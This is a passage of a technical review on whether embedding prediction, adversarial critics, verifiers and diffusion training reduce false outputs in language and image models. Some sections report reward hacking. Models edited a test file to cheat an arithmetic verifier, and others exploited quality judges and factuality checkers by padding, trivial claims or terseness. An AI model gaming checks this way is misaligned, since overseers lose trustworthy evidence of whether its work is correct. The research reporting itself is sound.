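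Chen and colleagues argue that embeddings make answers easier to predict. Asked what will happen if someone flips a light switch, a person might say that the lamp will turn off or that the room will go dark. The two answers share almost no words, so a language model has to learn them as separate strings. A text encoder can place their embeddings close together, so the average of the two is also a good answer.

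This works for answers that agree. "Paris" and "Lyon" contradict each other, so an encoder that gave them the same embedding would lose the fact someone was asking about. VL-JEPA's contrastive loss gives some protection because it pushes each prediction away from the answers to other questions in the batch. If "Oslo" were one of those answers, the loss would discourage predictions close to it. The text encoder is also trained, so it can move the embedding of "Oslo" away from the prediction.

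One of the paper's tests measures how well the text encoder distinguishes correct descriptions of a picture from slightly altered, false ones. Each item has two correct descriptions and a third made false by one change. The encoder passes if it embeds the two correct descriptions closer to each other than either is to the false one. VL-JEPA's encoder passed 63.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the best of three rival encoders. When the false description swapped two objects, as in "a cat chasing a dog" for "a dog chasing a cat", VL-JEPA's encoder passed only 42.0% of the time, and only 29.8% after fine-tuning on questions and answers. A small distance between two embeddings is therefore weak evidence that both descriptions are true.

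Chen and colleagues trained one system to predict embeddings and another to predict tokens, using the same data and the same frozen picture encoder. They scored the systems' video captions with CIDEr, which gives higher scores to captions that share phrases, especially unusual ones, with reference captions. They also measured how often each system's top five labels for a video included the right one.

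| Training examples | Captions, embeddings | Captions, tokens | Classification, embeddings | Classification, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 15 million | 14.8 | 7.1 | 41.0% | 27.2% |

The embedding predictor also had half as many trainable parameters. This comparison is the best evidence that predicting embeddings can help with language, at least early in training. The advantage might not last, because the system reached a CIDEr caption score of 14.7 after five million examples and gained almost nothing from the next ten million. The systems also used different pretrained text components, so the objective may not account for the whole gap. CIDEr doesn't measure factual accuracy either, so a caption can score well by sharing many phrases with the reference and still mention a dog that isn't in the video.

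In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen, so that the targets couldn't collapse, and replaced the contrastive loss with squared error. Accuracy in classifying videos fell from 23.3% to 13.5%, and the share of searches that returned the right video as the top result fell from 30.3% to 11.7%. Accuracy on questions about pictures barely changed, from 44.3% to 43.7%. Averaging could explain this difference, since a video has many suitable descriptions and a question such as "how many cups are there?" has one answer. But the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

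Before fine-tuning, the full-sized VL-JEPA averaged 52.5% across eight video classification tests, against 44.7% for the best comparable encoder, with its largest leads on tests of motion. After fine-tuning, it identified which of four clips explained the change between two pictures 65.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger language model that takes pictures as input, scored 57.0%. On long videos, VL-JEPA can run its decoder only when its predicted embedding changes. This produced captions as good as those written at fixed intervals, with about a third as many calls to the decoder.

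Its results on hallucination are less impressive. POPE and POPEv2 test for it with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

| Model | POPE | POPEv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | not reported | 91.3% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| VL-JEPA (1.6 billion parameters) | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9% | not reported |
| SmolVLM-500M | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| InstructBLIP (13 billion) | 79.0% | not reported |
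| Qwen2-VL-72B | not reported | 79.4% |

All the other models in the table generate tokens. VL-JEPA beats some much larger models, but so does SmolVLM-500M, which has less than a third of VL-JEPA's parameters. Qwen2-VL-72B also scores well below the two-billion-parameter version of the same model, so size is a poor guide to performance on POPEv2. The models learned from different data, and Chen and colleagues took most of the scores from earlier papers. They didn't report POPE scores for the two systems they had trained on the same data, which would have been a much better test of whether predicting embeddings reduces hallucination.

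In these tests, VL-JEPA also chose its answers from a list instead of writing them. The researchers encoded the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the system picked the one closest to its prediction. It could choose the wrong answer, but it couldn't add invented details. Invented objects tend to appear in free descriptions. Atabuzzaman and Thomas counted them for diffusion models, but Chen and colleagues didn't count them in VL-JEPA's captions. A caption would also depend on the decoder, which has to put into words a predicted embedding that may not match any real sentence.

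### Factual questions

These picture tests provide little evidence about knowledge of facts such as birthdays, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests of perception over tests of knowledge. The closest test of factual knowledge in this work is NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on it, treating each question and its answer as a pair. The model answered 20.1% of the test questions correctly after ordinary training and 21.6% after LLM-JEPA training. The difference was consistent enough across five runs that it is unlikely to be due to chance. To get this improvement, Huang and colleagues gave the embedding term 1,024 times the weight of the next-token loss.

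They counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, and didn't separate wrong answers from refusals. Every training question came with an answer, so the model had no examples of refusals to learn from, and most of its misses were probably false statements. If all of them were, the JEPA term reduced false answers from 79.9% to 78.4%. The model could recall slightly more, but this doesn't show that it got better at recognising what it didn't know. Pu and colleagues report that ER-JEPA also beats LLM-JEPA on NQ-Open, but they too measured only accuracy.

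## Does a critic detect falsehood or only unusual output?

A model that recalls more facts may still guess when it lacks one. A critic could catch the wrong guesses if it could tell false statements from true ones, but a GAN's discriminator instead learns to tell generated samples from real ones.

### A false date looks like a true one

The sentence "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June" is false, because his birthday is in autumn. Suppose a discriminator trains on many real sentences about birthdays, and on sentences from a generator that knows none of the dates. Each date appears in about one in 365 of the real sentences. If the generator writes "1 January" in 5% of its sentences, the best rating the discriminator can give that date is

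0.0027 / (0.0027 + 0.05) = 0.05.

The low rating trains the generator to write "1 January" less often, even for people born on that day. Once the generator spreads its dates evenly, the discriminator rates every date 0.5. It can still reject "31 June", which real text hardly ever contains, but nearly all the generator's dates are still wrong.

The perfect discriminator in the theory of GANs would reject every false date, provided the real data contain no errors. An actual discriminator learns from a sample. If the sample includes Kalai's birthday, the discriminator may memorise it and reject other dates. If not, it can't tell the true date from a false one. A discriminator built from a pretrained language model has learned many more facts, but from pretraining rather than from comparing real text with generated text.

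Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Like Kalavasis and colleagues, they treat the truth as an unknown set from a known list of candidates. For most such lists, a detector given only true statements can't determine whether a model ever produces a falsehood. In the example of the whole numbers, a model that can output any of them hallucinates only if the true set is missing one, and no quantity of true examples can show whether it is. Labelled falsehoods remove this obstacle, just as they remove the trade-off between accuracy and breadth.

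A GAN's discriminator is trained on negative examples, but these are labelled as generated rather than false. When the generator writes a correct birthday, the discriminator is still trained to reject it.

### Tumours added and removed

The clearest evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers can compare a generated image with the true one. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models to turn one type of brain scan (Flair) into another (T1). They started with 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of T1 training images that showed tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps.

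They trained three kinds of model on each mix, 33 models in all. CycleGAN learns from unpaired images, so its discriminator only tests whether the output looks like a T1 scan. A conditional GAN learns from pairs, and its discriminator receives the original scan along with the translation. The third kind has no discriminator and minimises the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the true T1 image.

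The generator can raise its ratings by erasing tumours if they are more common in its output than in the training images. Suppose CycleGAN preserves every tumour, so half of its output shows one, but only 10% of the T1 training images do. A discriminator that looks only for tumours would rate an image with a tumour 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and a healthy image 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. CycleGAN also has to be able to turn its output back into the original scan, but this doesn't protect the tumour, because the generator can hide the information needed for this in other parts of the picture.

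A separate classifier, used in place of a doctor, found tumours in more of CycleGAN's translations as the share of tumours in the T1 training images rose. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when none of those images contained tumours, and added them to healthy patients' scans when all of them did. The conditional GAN was less affected by the share of tumours, although its pixel errors still varied with it. The model without a discriminator was the least affected, and failed mainly when its training images contained no tumours, so it had never learned to draw one.

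The classifier was right only 80% of the time, but a constant error rate can't explain a trend across 11 mixes. The comparison between methods is less reliable because the test was harder for CycleGAN. Its Flair images were always half healthy and half diseased, whatever the T1 mix, while the other two methods trained on matched pairs with the same share of tumours on both sides. Cohen, Luck and Honari concluded that doctors shouldn't make diagnoses from such translations.

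Paired training reduces the problem without removing it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, attributes some of the remaining hallucinations to discriminators that give too much weight to features such as tumours. It suggests an additional loss that compares the output with the true image in regions that experts have marked.

In *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024) found that GANs that generate pictures of stained tissue from unstained samples make some errors that are obvious at a glance and others that look like genuine stained tissue but don't match the patient's own. Only a comparison with the real stain reveals the second kind. The researchers note that unusual input is also a poor warning sign, since a model can handle an unusual sample well and fail on an ordinary one.

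### Whether diffusion models do the same

Diffusion models have no discriminator, but they also learn to produce realistic images. Suppose that 20% of patients with a particular blurred scan have a lesion and the other 80% have healthy tissue. A model that always shows healthy tissue will be wrong 20% of the time. A model that matches the variety of real scans will produce a more realistic set of images but make more errors. It will draw a lesion for 20% of these patients, chosen at random because the blurred scan doesn't show who has one, and will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases.

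*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that image restoration involves a trade-off between realistic output and low uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by how widely the errors spread. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because the damaged image has lost information, and a model with perfectly realistic output must have at least twice that minimum. When the errors follow a bell curve, this is because the randomness of the model's own guess adds to the uncertainty about the truth. The proof applies to any model, with or without a critic.

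They also tested GANs, diffusion models and other methods on enlarging small photographs. No method combined high realism with low uncertainty. Near the limit, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of pictures showed the same pattern.

More recent work treats convincing errors as a distinct problem for diffusion models. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates visibly implausible artefacts from plausible details that the measurement doesn't support. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately creates hallucinations with a diffusion model, including some that agree with the scanner's readings, so checking against those readings would not expose them.

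But diffusion can also help. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) uses a diffusion process to refine another model's reconstruction, which reduced hallucinations and improved volume estimates for important tissues by more than 15%.

Automatic measures of image quality can also miss hallucinations. According to the review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, many of the best entries in a competition to reconstruct MRI scans from limited data contained hallucinations that a standard similarity score did not detect. Some of these hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal.

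*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (Schuit, Parra and Besa, 2025) tested realism and accuracy separately. Three radiologists looked at pairs of chest X-rays, one real and one generated by a GAN or a diffusion model. They declined to choose in about 42% of cases and otherwise identified the generated image only 50.4% of the time. But many of the generated images didn't show the requested condition. The radiologists saw lung opacity, a cloudy area, in 7% of the GAN images meant to show it and 27% of the diffusion images. They saw it in only 42% of the real images with that label, probably because the pictures were so small. Both models did much better with fluid around the lungs, which the radiologists saw in 61% of the relevant GAN images, 83% of the diffusion images and 70% of the real ones.

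### A critic that can check the reasoning

A critic has a better chance in mathematics, because it can often find an error from the text alone. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, trained a language model to solve problems together with a discriminator, also a language model, that checks its reasoning. They cut each solution into slices of about 320 tokens, and the discriminator labels each slice as sound or unsound. The solver's reward is

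R = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + (share of sound slices).

A right answer with eight sound slices out of ten earns 1.8, and a wrong answer with the same slices earns 0.8.

The discriminator first learns from slices that OpenAI's o4-mini labelled as sound or unsound. During joint training, it gets one reward for distinguishing the solver's slices from reference solutions, as in a GAN, and another for labels that match whether the final answer was right. In one example, the solver's slice implied that every multiple of 4 is the difference between the squares of two positive whole numbers. The discriminator rejected the slice and gave 4 as a counterexample, since it would need 2² − 0² and 0 is not positive.

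The researchers tested two small models on seven sets of mathematics problems. Each score is an average over 30 runs.

| Test | Qwen-7B before | Qwen-7B after | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.0% | 61.3% | 43.7% | 53.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.0% | 44.3% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| LiveMathBench-Hard | 18.4% | 24.9% | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.5% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 50.9% |
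| AMC 2023 | 90.3% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 92.2% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

Only part of the gain comes from adversarial training. On AIME 2024, ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers raised Qwen's score from 54.0% to 56.3%. Adding a fixed discriminator raised it to 58.6%, and training the discriminator and the solver together raised it to 61.3%. The score was 60.2% when joint training rewarded the discriminator only for telling generated slices from reference slices. Even then, the discriminator had already learned from the o4-mini labels, and the solver still earned a reward for right answers.

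The discriminator can also guide the solver without the final answer. In another experiment, Liu, Ye and colleagues stopped each solution after three slices and used only the discriminator's labels as the reward. The solver scored 57.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above ordinary reinforcement learning, after six hours of training instead of 16. So a critic can train a solver to be correct where it can evaluate each step.

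The same method can teach style instead. When the researchers trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, the solver learned to write more like Gemini. Human experts could distinguish its reasoning from Gemini's in 82.3% of cases before this training and 55.9% afterwards. The drop shows better imitation but doesn't show that the reasoning became more accurate.

### Letting a verifier decide what is correct

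Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for what it does best. A separate verifier checks each answer, for example by running a program's tests, and the discriminator estimates how likely it is that the answer came from the human examples. The reward is the product

R = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D.

A correct answer with a discriminator score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, and a wrong answer gets zero, however human it looks. The verifier determines which answers are correct, so the discriminator only influences which of those the model is more likely to produce.

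Damani and colleagues tested this on repairing faulty programs, where human programmers usually change as little as possible. A model trained with only the verifier produced working programs but often rewrote them from scratch. With only the discriminator, it made small, human-looking edits but was no more accurate. Training with both raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. They note that if correctness had been easy to learn from the human fixes, the discriminator would have worked as a verifier by itself. But they also cite an earlier system, RARO, that learned to reason well from demonstrations and an adversarial critic with no separate verifier, so their result may not hold for every task.

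A discriminator can also help when the verifier is flawed. In an arithmetic task, the model could cheat the verifier by changing the test file instead of solving the problem. Models that first learned from examples and then trained with the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator added, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 20% at the start to 60%. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign of generated output.

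This worked because cheating was unusual, appearing in only a tenth of the examples. If it had appeared in most of them, the discriminator would presumably have rewarded it. Multiplying the two scores also mattered, because when the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer still earned a point from the verifier even if the discriminator rejected it.

For a claim about someone's birthday, a language model trained this way would need a verifier that could check the date. The discriminator could make the sentence sound natural, but it couldn't replace the verifier.

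### Adversarial training against a source document

Researchers have also applied adversarial training directly to hallucination. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes answers that a document doesn't support, and a detector tries to identify them. The detector can compare each answer with the document instead of judging whether the answer sounds typical.

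The generator's reward is highest when the detector usually misses a hallucination but sometimes catches it. If the detector catches it in three of ten attempts, the reward is 0.7. If it never does, the reward is zero, because an example the detector always gets wrong may be too hard to learn from.

Without safeguards, the generator scored very highly by writing accurate answers instead of hallucinations. The detector correctly did not flag them, but the training program counted each one as a missed hallucination. None of the ten answers that the researchers inspected contained a hallucination. They therefore required each answer either to leave out the known correct answer or to name something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then produced trivial replies and refusals, so the researchers penalised those too. With all the safeguards, nine of ten inspected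 answers contained real hallucinations.

The detector's F1 score on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers agree with their sources, rose from 72.9 after the first round to 74.3 after the third, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. On a second set of tests, another detector's score rose from 82.5 to 84.4 in two rounds. When the researchers kept the generator fixed, this detector's score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, so it needed new kinds of error to keep improving.

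These results are good evidence that adversarial training can improve a fact-checker. They don't show that it makes a chatbot more truthful, because the generator in this experiment was learning to write falsehoods.

### Discriminators, reward models and checkers

Most chatbots already learn from another kind of critic, a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. It can detect an error, but it also rewards anything else people like. A checker instead compares the reply with sources. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used several critics to train the same model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning.

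Their quality judge is a language model that rates replies from 0 to 10, much as a reward model would. VeriScore splits a reply into claims and calculates the share that retrieved documents support. Their own method, a binary check, scores the whole reply 1 if it finds no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often another language model prefers the replies to a set of reference replies.

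| Critic used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The quality judge made long answers slightly less accurate. Correcting a factual error in one reply raised its rating by only 0.1, so a model can gain more by adding detail than by getting the facts right. The checkers worked much better. After training with the binary check, the average biography contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but nearly all the claims that disappeared were false, and the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The accuracy test, like the checkers, compared claims with retrieved documents, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

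Models can exploit each of these critics in a different way. A generator can exploit a discriminator by copying superficial features of the real data. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead worked better.

A model can raise its VeriScore with statements that are true but trivial or irrelevant, which may explain the drop in its AlpacaEval score. Replacing the binary check with a factuality rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's bias toward certain writing styles. The binary check gives no partial credit, but a model can still pass it by saying very little, as Chen, Asai and colleagues saw when they set too small a penalty for departing from the original model.

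Because the binary check penalises only contradictions, it can also miss false claims about obscure facts. For example, it doesn't penalise a false birthday if none of the retrieved documents gives the person's date of birth. VeriScore would count the false date as unsupported, but it would count the correct date as unsupported too.

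## Do the alternatives learn differently?

Models sometimes give false answers about facts that were in their training text. A better way of learning might prevent these errors by storing the facts in a usable form, but no design can recover a birthday that the text never gave. Critics blame next-token training for models that learn "A is B" but can't infer "B is A", that learn shortcuts instead of planning, and that need enormous amounts of text.

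### Facts that work in only one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on similar questions about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

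The web probably mentions Cruise's mother far more often in one order than in the other, so the researchers also invented people and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave GPT-3 a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and never if they had put the name first. In the second case, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did including other facts in both orders. Yet models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they store during training.

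Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trace the failure through a transformer with one layer. If token B is in the input, it adds

α·Y(A,B)

to the score of candidate A. Y(A,B) is a stored number for how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention the model pays to B. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y(B,A), because the model has to predict B after reading A. It never has to predict A after reading B, so Y(A,B) doesn't change. A masked diffusion model sometimes has to fill in "■ is B", which does raise Y(A,B). In most current networks this number doesn't depend on where B stands, so it also helps with "B is ■".

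A model's ability to answer reversed questions depends on its network design as well as its training objective. On ten-token sequences, a one-layer diffusion model with the usual way of marking positions got 43% of reversed questions right, while an autoregressive model got none. The diffusion model's score fell to about 12% with an older method that mixes position into the stored evidence, and rose to almost 100% with a third method.

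Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned full-sized models on facts in one direction and tested them in both.

| Model | Parent and child, as trained | Parent and child, reversed | General facts, as trained | General facts, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
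| Qwen3.5-4B (autoregressive) | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The difference is large and persists in Qwen3.5, a recent reasoning model. But the diffusion models were usually less accurate in the direction they had trained on.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on LLaDA, reports the same pattern without any fine-tuning. Models were given one line from each of 496 pairs of neighbouring lines in famous Chinese poems and had to produce either the next line or the previous one.

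| Model | Following line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA is much more balanced between giving a poem's next line and its preceding line, but mostly because it is worse at giving the next line. It beats Qwen on preceding lines by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance with 496 pairs. If users asked for both lines equally often, LLaDA would be right 46% of the time and GPT-4o 59%.

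Diffusion models can still fail at reversal. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", and then on questions in the same direction. LLaDA answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 47% on "Who is B's child?" and to 25% on "Whose parent is B?" It also fell to 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the wording rather than the direction. About 27% of the errors involved names that LLaDA had broken up, because it hides and predicts parts of a name separately.

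Bidirectional training also helps only if the model is trained on the prediction it will later have to make. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT, which predicts hidden words, on facts about fictional celebrities. Half the facts appeared in both directions. BERT could reverse 86.4% of the others, but none when the training never hid the name it would later have to supply. Its internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. This fits the one-layer analysis, in which Y(A,B) and Y(B,A) are separate numbers and masking happens to train both.

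An autoregressive model can get the same practice. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to predict each sentence from left to right after seeing a copy with words missing. It reversed 45.0% of the celebrity facts, while models with ordinary training stayed near zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). This largely removed the problem without changing the models' design, but it doubled the number of training tokens.

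A JEPA can also learn to reverse facts that it has seen in only one direction. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that ordinary transformers learned reversal well when each person was a single symbol, but accuracy dropped to zero when each person had a two-part name. They think this is because the network represents a person one way when reading the name and another way when predicting it. They built a JEPA that predicts the person's embedding instead of the tokens of the name, with a contrastive loss to keep different people's embeddings distinct. It could reverse many of the facts.

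Deeper versions did worse, and some fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each first name and each surname. Wang and Sun also had to specify in advance where a person's embedding would form, which is much harder to know for ordinary text. Their result supports LeCun's view that predicting embeddings can improve learning, but only on an artificial task that they designed to suit it.

Learning to reverse facts can correct some wrong answers, but it can also create falsehoods. For example, "every spaniel is a dog" doesn't mean that every dog is a spaniel. Jeon and colleagues don't address how a model learns which relations are reversible, or when it reverses too much. Better reversal also didn't make the diffusion models more truthful overall, since Guo and Tan found that LLaDA and Dream hallucinated more than their autoregressive counterparts.

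### Shortcuts under teacher forcing

Prediction is easier for an autoregressive model in training than in use, because in training it predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it. This method is called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle in which seeing the correct tokens prevents the model from learning the task.

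The puzzle is like a railway map with five lines running out from a central station. The prompt lists every pair of neighbouring stops in random order, then gives the central station and the last stop on one line. The model has to write the route between them. The lines never branch, so the model only has to choose which line to take, and the simplest way is to work back from the destination to the centre.

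Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the route. To predict the third stop, for example, the model is given the correct second stop and only has to find the pair that contains it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to use the destination only by being trained to predict the first stop.

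That isn't enough, because finding the first stop takes several look-ups in a row, and getting only some of them right doesn't improve the prediction. If the model had ten possible operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and perhaps only one would work. Learning to predict the later stops could have taught the model the intermediate steps, but the cheat has made those stops too easy to predict.

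The researchers trained GPT-2, a smaller transformer and Mamba on 200,000 puzzles, until the models made no mistakes on the training set. On new puzzles of the same shape, all of them chose the first stop at random, so they were right about 20% of the time when there were five lines. When the researchers started them on a wrong line, the models nearly always followed it to the end, which confirms that they had learned the cheat.

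In this failure, the first token is usually wrong and the rest follow the chosen line without error, unlike in LeCun's formula, where errors build up gradually.

The same networks solved the puzzle with next-token training when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that each route started at the destination. The failure therefore comes from combining next-token training with answers whose first step depends on the last step. A model could avoid the failure by writing the route backwards as working before giving its answer. The puzzle's training examples contain no such working, but current reasoning models produce working by default.

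Several other objectives also succeed, at least on some versions of the puzzle:

- **Training without the teacher.** Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier stops with a dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole route from the map. This solved some of the easier puzzles, but on most of the others the models couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method didn't work consistently.
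- **Predicting several tokens at once.** *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) explains how this can teach a small transformer to work back from the destination. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on the largest puzzle, with five lines and paths of length five. Training a model to predict the order in which later tokens would appear solved that puzzle perfectly.
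- **Masked diffusion.** In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models solved nearly all puzzles with five lines, while an autoregressive model stayed at one in five. Random masking sometimes hides the start of a route and leaves the end visible, which lets the model practise working backwards. However, training was unstable.
- **Predicting the next embedding.** Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, kept the next-token loss and added one that resembles a JEPA's. From its current internal state and the next token, the model also has to predict its next internal state. This solved every version they tried. It needs no paired texts, unlike LLM-JEPA, and the finished model still writes one token at a time.

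The evidence that the training objective can block learning is strong, but the puzzle is an extreme case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls it a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that something similar happens with stories that open with a conflict and give the backstory later, because the author must plan the backstory first.

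A route to the wrong destination contradicts the prompt, so in this puzzle better learning means fewer false statements. But the prompt contains everything the model needs, so the experiments don't show whether a model that learned to plan would also make fewer claims about facts it doesn't know.

### Reading the same text again

Developers may run short of new text, so it matters how much a model can gain from training on the same text repeatedly. For autoregressive models, up to four passes over a text, or epochs, are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models could benefit from up to 100 passes. The autoregressive models did better with little computing power, but they soon stopped improving. With enough computing power, the diffusion models overtook them, both in predicting unseen text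 and on a range of language tasks.

Masking probably helps because it changes the prediction task on each pass through a text. An autoregressive model always makes the same ten predictions from a text of ten tokens. A diffusion model rarely trains on the same masked version twice, because there are 1,023 ways to hide at least one of those tokens.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones later when trained on more or better text, and earlier when the models were larger. In one experiment, they trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on ten billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the other within a budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 passes over the data.

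Training a diffusion model for 100 passes over its data takes about 25 times as much computation as training it for four. An earlier study had estimated that diffusion models need 16 times as much computation as autoregressive ones to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues question how much that figure matters, partly because predicting text is only an indirect measure of how well a model performs tasks. They trained both kinds of model on the same data, and their diffusion model, LLaDA, matched the autoregressive models overall on six tasks for the same amount of computation.

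Researchers also disagree about how much of the benefit requires diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to randomly masking the input. It also reports similar gains from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and from weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Developers can use both with autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped autoregressive models but didn't close the gap with diffusion models. Another attempt to close that gap produced the method that Coda-Forno and colleagues used with Gemma, which places a copy with missing words before each text.

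So diffusion has an advantage when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Commercial developers have not been that short of text. It also isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain over an autoregressive model trained with the best of these techniques.

A model can learn efficiently without making fewer false statements, as LLaDA shows. It trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for LLaMA-3-8B, yet the two base models scored almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (65.9% for LLaDA and 65.4% for LLaMA). LLaDA also scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (46.4% to 44.0%). But on Guo and Tan's short factual questions, LLaDA got fewer right and more wrong. It may have trained on less text about those subjects.

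Training on the same text repeatedly can help a model memorize a birthday that appears in it only once. But the minimum error in Kalai and colleagues' theorem comes from facts that are missing from the text, and training on it 100 times doesn't add them.

### Learning physics from video

LeCun expects JEPAs to learn how the physical world works by watching it. *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested V-JEPA with a method psychologists use on babies. Babies tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a toy that passes behind a screen and never comes out.

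The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. As each video played, the model predicted the embeddings of what would come next, and the researchers compared those predictions with the embeddings of what actually happened. V-JEPA passed a pair if its error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 62% on InfLevel, a harder set.

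Models that predict pixels did much worse, scoring closer to chance, as did multimodal language models, which take video as input and answer in words. The comparison with pixel predictors supports LeCun's claim that predicting embeddings favours what matters in a scene over its visual detail. The comparison with language models is weaker evidence, because they had to report which video was impossible, while the researchers measured V-JEPA's prediction error directly. A language model might detect the impossible event and still give the wrong answer.

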